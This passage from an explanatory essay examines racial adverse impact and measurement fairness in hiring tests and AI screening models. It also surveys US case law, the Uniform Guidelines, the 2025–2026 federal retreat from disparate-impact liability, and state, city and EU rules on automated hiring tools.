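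They also show that the method can hurt some of the people it is supposed to help. Suppose the ordinary model rates group A 0.3 higher on average. The model can close the gap by adding 0.5 to the rating of anyone who went to the schools in the earlier examples, which 80% of group B and 20% of group A attended. Half of all applicants get the bonus, so the employer has to raise the pass mark by roughly 0.25 to pass the same number of people. Members of group B who went to other schools are then about 0.25 worse off, while members of group A who went to these schools are about 0.25 better off. Zhang and colleagues warn that the minority applicants who lose out may be among the best qualified, because their inputs resemble those of the higher-rated group.

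The proof assumes that the job ratings are accurate, and the seriousness of the predictive bias depends on whether they are. If supervisors had rated group B 0.3 too low, removing the gap would bring the groups' average ratings closer to their true performance. The earlier proofs established that an invariant test can also show predictive bias, so this result alone does not make a penalised model unfair. The harm to people with atypical backgrounds would remain in either case.

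A team led by Louis Hickman tried a gentler approach in the same article, adding copies of high-performing minority applicants' records to the training data until the racial groups had equal average performance. This reduced the racial gap in the model's ratings only slightly and made the model slightly less accurate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that machine learning may bring incremental improvements but is unlikely to solve the problem of adverse impact.

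Xu and Zhang argue in *Goal Orientation for Fair Machine Learning* that developers need different designs for screening and final selection, because a risky choice has different harms and benefits in each. An employer who wrongly advances a doubtful applicant at the screening stage wastes the time of one interview, whereas a wrong final choice results in a bad hire. This is a good reason to set a lower pass mark for a noisy test when people will assess the applicants again.

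Vendors also search for less discriminatory models by trial and error. According to Brookings, they usually build a model, test it for adverse impact, remove the inputs responsible and rebuild it. If a CV screener favours people who mention lacrosse, for example, the developer bans the word, hoping the software will find a more general sign of teamwork, such as "team".

A gap that disappears in the developer's test data may return among applicants. With 100 people in each group and pass rates near 50%, the measured difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A developer who tries dozens of models and keeps the one with the smallest gap will therefore often pick one whose gap is small by chance.

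The records of pymetrics show that adverse impact can return in this way. In a study that the company funded, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and found that all had been constrained during training to avoid adverse impact. Yet in practice, about a tenth of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues put the share at 3% for sales jobs and 17% for computing and mathematical jobs. The records do not show whether this was due to chance in testing, a different mix of applicants or something else.

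### Testing something other than verbal ability

Employers can also replace the verbal test. De Corte and colleagues describe a 1996 study in which Elaine Pulakos and Neal Schmitt compared a verbal ability test with biodata, a situational judgement test and a structured interview. The Black–White gap was 1.03 standard deviations on the verbal test, 0.63 on all four measures combined and 0.23 on the three alternatives combined. Replacing the verbal test with the alternatives therefore reduced the gap by about twice as much as adding them to it.

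In 2021, Alexander Burgoyne, Cody Mashburn and Randall Engle proposed tests of attention control as another substitute. Attention control is the ability to stay focused on a task and resist distraction, and it depends less on vocabulary and schooling than verbal ability does.

The main objection is that a test with a smaller gap may measure less of what the job requires. Cucina and Walmsley (2018) go further in *Why g Is More Valid Than We Thought* and argue that a cognitive ability test with high validity and low adverse impact cannot exist. This might be so because less reliable tests show smaller gaps. If two groups differ by one standard deviation in an ability, an unbiased test of it will show a gap of 0.3 standard deviations only if its reliability is 0.09, which makes it almost pure noise.

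That argument assumes that existing tests measure the ability fairly and that the job depends on the same ability. If a flaw in the test causes part of the gap, removing the flaw will narrow the gap without making the test less reliable. If the job depends more on attention than on reading, a test of attention may have both a smaller gap and a higher validity. An employer can check whether the new test predicts the verbal parts of the work, such as errors in letters to customers, as well as the old one did. If it does not, the employer has narrowed the gap by giving up information about those tasks.

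### Checks before using a score

A developer can run most of the following checks before a score affects any applicant. The sample sizes give roughly an 80% chance of detecting the stated difference if the groups are equal in size.

| Check | Problem it can reveal | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Compare single questions and subtests between groups | Questions or sections that understate one group | Answers to every question, and at least 200 people per group for each question |
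| Estimate reliability separately by group | A noisier score for one group | Two sittings by about 300 people per group, to tell 0.80 from 0.70 |
| Compare job ratings with a second measure of performance | Unfair training outcomes | Blind-graded work samples |
| Compare performance at equal scores | Over- or underprediction | Scores and performance for about 400 employees per group, to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations |
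| Build the model with and without the test | A test that adds a gap but little accuracy | Performance for about 700 employees, to detect a rise in validity from 0.30 to 0.32 |
| Try to predict race from the other inputs | Inputs that could carry a bias into the ratings or offset one | Inputs and race for applicants, but no performance data |
| Compare completion rates | A test that discourages one group from applying | Records of who started and who finished, by race |
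| Compare pass rates for each job at the planned pass mark | Adverse impact that combined figures hide | Ratings and race for applicants to that job |

Developers should check the job ratings first, because unfair ratings will make any comparison that uses them misleading. If blind-graded work samples show no gap between racial groups but supervisors' ratings do, the developer should train the model to predict the work-sample grades or another outcome.

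A model with equal pass rates across groups still needs the other checks. Brookings gives the example of a model that predicts performance perfectly in one group and no better than chance in another. It could pass the same share of each group, but many of the people it selected from the second group would struggle in the job. A model can also have high overall accuracy while failing one group. If it is always right about 95% of applicants and always wrong about a 5% minority, it is still 95% accurate.

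Checking inputs one at a time works for a test with forty questions, but Rottman and colleagues note that it becomes unmanageable with tens of thousands of inputs. A developer can instead test the whole model by lowering every B applicant's test score by a known amount, such as 0.5, and counting how many fewer of them pass. This requires no performance data and shows how much harm an undetected bias of that size would do. If hardly anyone's result changes, the employer can worry less about small flaws in the test, but the test may not be worth using.

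Nearly every check requires data on applicants' or employees' race, which many people are reluctant to give an employer. The developer can keep this data separate from the model and use it only for testing. To get the larger samples, a vendor usually has to combine data from several clients with similar jobs. Brookings cautions that a model that is valid and free of adverse impact in a city may be neither in a rural area. An employer should therefore repeat the comparison of pass rates with its own applicants, and again whenever the job, the pass mark or the places where it recruits change.

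## What the law accepts as proof that a hiring test is fair

American courts seldom consider whether a hiring test measures verbal ability equally across racial groups. They look first at pass rates and then at whether the test is related to the job. An employer can therefore win a case even if its test understates one group's ability. It can also lose because the test has little to do with the work, even if the test measures everyone accurately.

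### Griggs v. Duke Power and the three steps

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars employers from discriminating by race, took effect on 2 July 1965. Until that year, the Duke Power Company had confined Black workers at one of its North Carolina plants to the lowest-paid department. On the day the law took effect, the company began requiring new employees in every other department to have a high-school diploma and pass two tests, the Wonderlic and a test of mechanical comprehension. The pass marks were close to the national median for high-school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

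In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971, reproduced on FindLaw), the Supreme Court held that if a requirement disproportionately excludes Black applicants, the employer has to show that it is related to the job. The Court ruled against Duke Power even though the lower courts had found no intention to discriminate, because good intentions were not enough. The company had never studied whether its tests predicted performance, and employees who had neither taken them nor finished high school were doing the same jobs satisfactorily.

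The Court also suggested that inferior, segregated schools had kept Black workers from showing their basic intelligence on such tests. This resembles what Jencks later called labelling bias, because the scores could have measured developed skill accurately while misrepresenting potential. But the ruling did not depend on this point, since even a perfectly accurate test would have failed if Duke Power could not show that it related to the job.

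Lawyers call this rule disparate impact, their term for adverse impact. In 1989 the Supreme Court made such cases harder for applicants to win by requiring them to persuade the court that a practice was unjustified. Congress reversed that in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which set out three steps.

| What has to be proved | By whom | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A particular practice causes a disparate impact | Applicant | Pass rates by group |
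| The practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | Employer | A validation study |
| The employer refuses an alternative that would serve it as well with less impact | Applicant | Validity and pass rates of both procedures |

The 1991 Act also allows a court to treat a whole decision process as one practice if nobody can separate its parts. This could matter for a screening model that combines a verbal score with hundreds of other inputs.

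Evidence about measurement could still help an applicant at the last step. If DIF analysis showed that six questions were harder for Black applicants than for other applicants of similar ability, the same test without those questions would be an obvious alternative. To run that analysis, the applicant would first need test-takers' answers to every question, which the employer or vendor holds.

The best-known legal agreement about individual test questions used a cruder standard. In 1984, ETS settled a case over an Illinois licensing exam by agreeing to prefer questions on which Black and White candidates' success rates differed by no more than 15 percentage points. The rule compared all Black and White candidates, not just those of similar ability, so it could favour questions that measured ability poorly. ETS's president later called the settlement a mistake.

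The Supreme Court considered a test of vocabulary and reading in *Washington v. Davis* (1976). Black applicants to the Washington police failed it about four times as often as White applicants. They lost the case, mainly because they had sued under the Constitution, which forbids only intentional discrimination. The Court also accepted that the test was justified because its scores were related to results in police training, without evidence about job performance.

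### Validation studies under the Uniform Guidelines

For the second step, employers have mostly relied on the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted them with three other federal agencies. Under the Guidelines, a procedure with adverse impact, usually judged by the four-fifths rule, is considered discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. Employers do not have to validate a procedure that has no adverse impact.

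The Guidelines accept three kinds of study. A criterion-related study correlates scores with job performance. A content study shows that the test samples the work, for example by having applicants for a claims-handling job read real letters. A construct study shows that the test measures a trait, such as verbal comprehension, and that the trait matters in the job. Construct studies come closest to the factor research described earlier, but the Guidelines don't require equal measurement intercepts across groups.

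In a criterion-related study, the correlation should normally be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation is 0.16, the average that Sackett and colleagues found for general ability tests, an employer needs about 300 employees in the study to have an 80% chance of a significant result. But a significant correlation across the whole workforce does not show that the test predicts equally well for each group.

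The technical section of the Guidelines, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2000), says a test may be unfair if one group scores lower and the difference does not reappear in job performance. It does not specify how much of the difference must reappear. Suppose two groups differ by one standard deviation on a test and by 0.3 in performance, and the test correlates 0.3 with performance. One regression line then fits both groups, so the test is fair by Cleary's rule but unfair by Thorndike's, because it selects far fewer people from the lower-scoring group than would succeed. The Guidelines also excuse employers from checking for unfairness when it is not technically feasible, and few employers have enough staff in each group to do it well.

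Other provisions concern how an employer uses the scores. The pass mark should normally match acceptable proficiency in the existing workforce. Evidence that justifies a pass mark may not justify ranking applicants by score if ranking has more adverse impact. These rules are sensible because the same test can exclude a few applicants or nearly all of them, depending on the pass mark. A test's reputation or its publisher's advertising does not count as evidence of validity.

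Courts have sometimes looked closely at the performance ratings too. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected a validation study of the Wonderlic and another test because supervisors had compared workers by a vague standard and the study covered experienced White employees, while many applicants were young, inexperienced and Black. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Court held that an employer cannot defend a test that screens out Black candidates by promoting enough of the Black candidates who pass. Under that ruling, a balanced final outcome does not excuse an unjustified automated screen at the first stage.

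### Race-adjusted scores and the firefighters' exam

In the 1980s the US Employment Service tried to keep the predictive value of the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) without its adverse impact. It converted each job-seeker's score to a percentile within one of three groups (Black, Hispanic and everyone else) and referred people to employers by percentile. With a gap of one standard deviation between the Black and White averages, a Black job-seeker who scored at the White average would be at the 84th percentile, while a White job-seeker with the same score would be at the 50th.

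The Justice Department objected in 1986 that adjusting the scores was discrimination, but the National Research Council's committee supported the adjustment. The committee reasoned that a weakly predictive test rejects a larger share of capable Black applicants than of capable White ones, which is unfair under Cole's 1973 definition. However, in the committee's own data, unadjusted scores already overpredicted Black employees' performance, and adjusting them would have increased the overprediction. The dispute was therefore between two definitions of fairness as well as two views of equal treatment.

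Congress ended the practice in 1991 by forbidding employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter test results because of race. An employer cannot add three points to Black applicants' scores even with proof that the test understates their ability by that much, nor deduct points with proof that it overstates their ability. To correct either error, the employer has to change the test or its weight for everybody. Courts have not settled whether the ban covers a penalised model, which uses race in training but not when it rates applicants.

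*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) limited when an employer can discard test results because of race. New Haven, Connecticut, gave promotion exams in its fire department. On the exam for lieutenants, 58% of White, 32% of Black and 20% of Hispanic candidates passed. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and discarded the results, and firefighters who had done well sued. The Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4. It held that an employer may discard results for racial reasons only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A gap in pass rates alone is not enough. The city would have needed strong evidence that the exam was not job-related or that an equally valid alternative had less impact.

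One suggestion was to change the weights of the written and oral parts from 60/40 to 30/70. The Court said that changing the weights after seeing the results might itself break the 1991 ban, but employers are allowed to consider fairness to all groups while designing a test. De Corte and colleagues' method of choosing weights is therefore much safer legally if the employer fixes the weights before anyone applies.

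### PACE and the Luevano decree

The US government's entrance exam, the Professional and Administrative Career Examination (PACE), had similar difficulties. It tested verbal comprehension, reasoning, judgement and number skills for 118 occupations. In figures from 1978, about 42% of White, 13% of Hispanic and 5% of Black test-takers passed. If scores followed a bell curve, the Black–White gap was about 1.4 standard deviations, well above the usual gap on general ability tests.

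Angel Luevano and other applicants sued the government in 1979, arguing that PACE had a severe adverse impact and had not been shown to relate to the jobs it was used to fill. The Carter administration settled in January 1981, and a federal court approved the settlement later that year. The settlement, known as the Luevano consent decree, ended PACE and required the government to check replacement exams for adverse impact. Because the case never went to trial, no court decided whether PACE was valid.

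The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs federal hiring policy, now regards the decree as a serious mistake. In *Restoring Merit With the Right Civil Service Exam*, Peters argues that PACE predicted job performance well and that its replacements were worse. OPM introduced a new written test in 1990, alongside a questionnaire on which applicants rated their own experience. Agencies had largely dropped the written test by late 1994. A supposedly temporary programme allowed them to hire graduates directly if they had a grade average of 3.5 or ranked in the top tenth of their class. From 1993 to 1997, the programme supplied between a third and nearly half of each year's hires into former PACE jobs. About three-quarters of its 1997 hires were White, so it did little for the groups the decree was meant to help.

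Parts of this case are strong, since self-ratings reward confidence and exaggeration, and a rule based on grades can exclude capable people just as a test can. Peters's dismissal of grades is less convincing. He puts their correlation with performance at about 0.20, which means they explain 4% of the variation in performance. Squaring the correlations for general ability tests in the same way gives less than 3% for the uncorrected average of 0.16 and about 10% for Sackett and colleagues' corrected figure of 0.31.

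Peters also blames the decree for the government's reliance on CVs and self-assessments, but by his own figures PACE had supplied only 7,587 of 152,771 competitive hires in the 1978 financial year. Most of the others had been hired through ratings of their paperwork. In *Sunsetting Luevano One Test at a Time*, OPM's director, Kupor (2026), says the decree prohibited skills-based assessments, although OPM had introduced the 1990 written test under it. Kupor says managers found the test did not bring them good candidates. Peters attributes its failure to staff cuts, agencies' dislike of centralised testing and their fear of lawsuits.

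The court ended the decree in August 2025, after OPM and the Justice Department reached an agreement with the original plaintiffs. OPM's hiring plan of May 2025 had already barred agencies from ranking candidates by self-assessment. OPM has also expanded USA Hire, its set of online tests. According to Peters, USA Hire issued about 26,000 assessments in June 2025 and 262,000 in June 2026. The first month fell during a government-wide hiring freeze, so the comparison exaggerates the growth. Peters gives no pass rates by race or validity figures for the new tests, so his account does not show whether they improve on PACE in either respect.

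### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims "to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible (Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The EEOC stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims, and in June 2026 it issued a plan that gave priority to intentional discrimination, according to the National Law Review.

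The legal argument followed on 9 June in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), from the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the rest of the government on the law. The office concluded that the EEOC's reading of Title VII was unconstitutional because it made employers liable for unequal outcomes whatever their likely intent, and so pushed them to make decisions by race. The office instead treats disparate impact only as a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination. Under this reading, aptitude tests, SAT scores and high-school diplomas are "presumptively job-related", and an employer is liable only if a requirement has no plausible connection to the job. Applicants would also have to prove that any alternative would work equally well, taking cost into account.

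The opinion's concern about incentives has some basis, since New Haven did discard an exam because of the race of those who passed. Unequal pass rates are also weak evidence of a bad test, because an employer who could select on job performance itself would often break the four-fifths rule. Validation is a heavy burden for a small firm. The Office of Legal Counsel counted 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study.

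The presumption is partly reasonable as a claim about evidence. The correlation between general ability test scores and job performance averages 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.09 between settings, so it would be positive in about 96% of settings. But a positive correlation may be very small, and it does not justify any particular pass mark. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* quotes the acting attorney general as saying businesses can now "hire based on performance". But a test score is a weak substitute for performance, and selecting on it excludes far more Black applicants than selecting on performance would.

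The presumption is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the Court struck down an aptitude test and a diploma requirement. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power. That is true, but the Court accepted that nobody had proved intent and still ruled against the company. The 1991 Act also requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related, and defines that word to include meeting the burden of persuasion.

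The opinion could also deter employers from reducing adverse impact voluntarily. It treats even race-neutral changes as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer who gave less weight to a verbal test for that reason might risk liability, although *Ricci* had left room for such choices at the design stage.

Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, who both used to chair the EEOC, joined other former leaders of the agency in answering the opinion on 1 July. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises their reply. They argue that since 1964 Title VII has covered practices that merely tend to deprive people of opportunities. They also object that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined, and on a case about congressional districts. In their view, the opinion offers no evidence that the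 established rules push employers to make decisions based on race, and it appears designed to let employers use unvalidated screens, including AI tools. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, adds that automated systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain.

The opinion does not bind courts or prevent private plaintiffs and states from suing. Economists and lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) therefore advise employers to keep monitoring pass rates. Some expect the opinion to serve as groundwork for asking the Supreme Court to reconsider *Griggs*.

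Federal agencies have begun to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines. OPM removed references to them from its hiring regulations effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. It kept the requirement that federal selection procedures be job-related and professionally developed. The EEOC's rescission is still pending. In its agenda, the EEOC projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* says the proposal has gone to the White House for review. There was no sign of a final rule by early December.

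Many workplace psychologists want to keep the Guidelines or modernise them. SIOP's *The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2025) argues that without them managers would fall back on personal impressions of merit, and employers would face inconsistent court rulings and state rules. The argument is sound, even though some of SIOP's members earn their living from validation work. Title VII would still require employers to justify their tests, but they would have less guidance on how to do it. SIOP's claim that validated procedures raise productivity by 20% to 50% is more doubtful, because the 2022 analysis by Sackett and colleagues, which SIOP cites, lowered many estimates of how well such procedures predict performance.

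### Rules that still apply to automated screens

The most prominent American case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says that employers using Workday's hiring software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, once in the middle of the night, within an hour of applying. Workday argued that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed disparate-impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent, which would make a vendor directly liable. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion expressly excludes age discrimination, so even a court that found the opinion persuasive would have no reason to apply it to the age claim.

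States, cities and the European Union have added rules of their own.

| Place | Rule and start | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023 | A yearly independent audit with published ratios by race and sex, and notice to applicants |
| California | Civil-rights rules on automated decisions, October 2025 | Compliance with state discrimination law, and records kept for four years |
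| Illinois | Amended Human Rights Act, January 2026 | No AI with a discriminatory effect, no postcodes as a proxy for race, and notice |
| Colorado | Replacement for the state's 2024 AI law, January 2027 | Notice, an explanation of adverse decisions, and human review |
| European Union | High-risk duties in the AI Act, December 2027 | Risk management, checks of data for bias, documentation and human oversight |

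New York's audit compares only pass rates. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require evidence that the tool predicts performance. Auditors may pool data from several employers, which can hide adverse impact in particular jobs. For tools that produce a score, they calculate the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Suppose a fifth of applicants are Black, the rest are White, and White applicants score 0.25 standard deviations higher on average. About 52% of White and 42% of Black applicants score above the median, so the audit reports a ratio of 0.81. If the employer interviews only the top tenth, the actual ratio is 0.63.

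Many employers may not publish an audit. In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, though some of the others may not have used a tool that the law covers. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had found one apparent violation among 32 companies, while state auditors found at least 17 at the same companies.

California's rules give employers a stronger reason to investigate, because a court can consider the quality and results of any bias testing, or the lack of it. Illinois bans both discriminatory effects and the use of postcodes as a proxy for race. The ban on effects matters more, because a model can draw similar information from schools or phrases in an interview. Colorado's 2024 law would have required employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the narrower law that replaced it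 drops this duty.

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that filter or evaluate job applicants as high-risk. Developers will have to examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, which could include the unequal measurement that American law tends not to address. But the Act sets no numerical standard for this, and an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027. A multiple-choice test with a fixed scoring key probably falls outside the Act, because the software follows only rules that people wrote. Existing EU law on indirect discrimination would still apply. Under that law, an employer whose test puts one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage has to show that the test is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.
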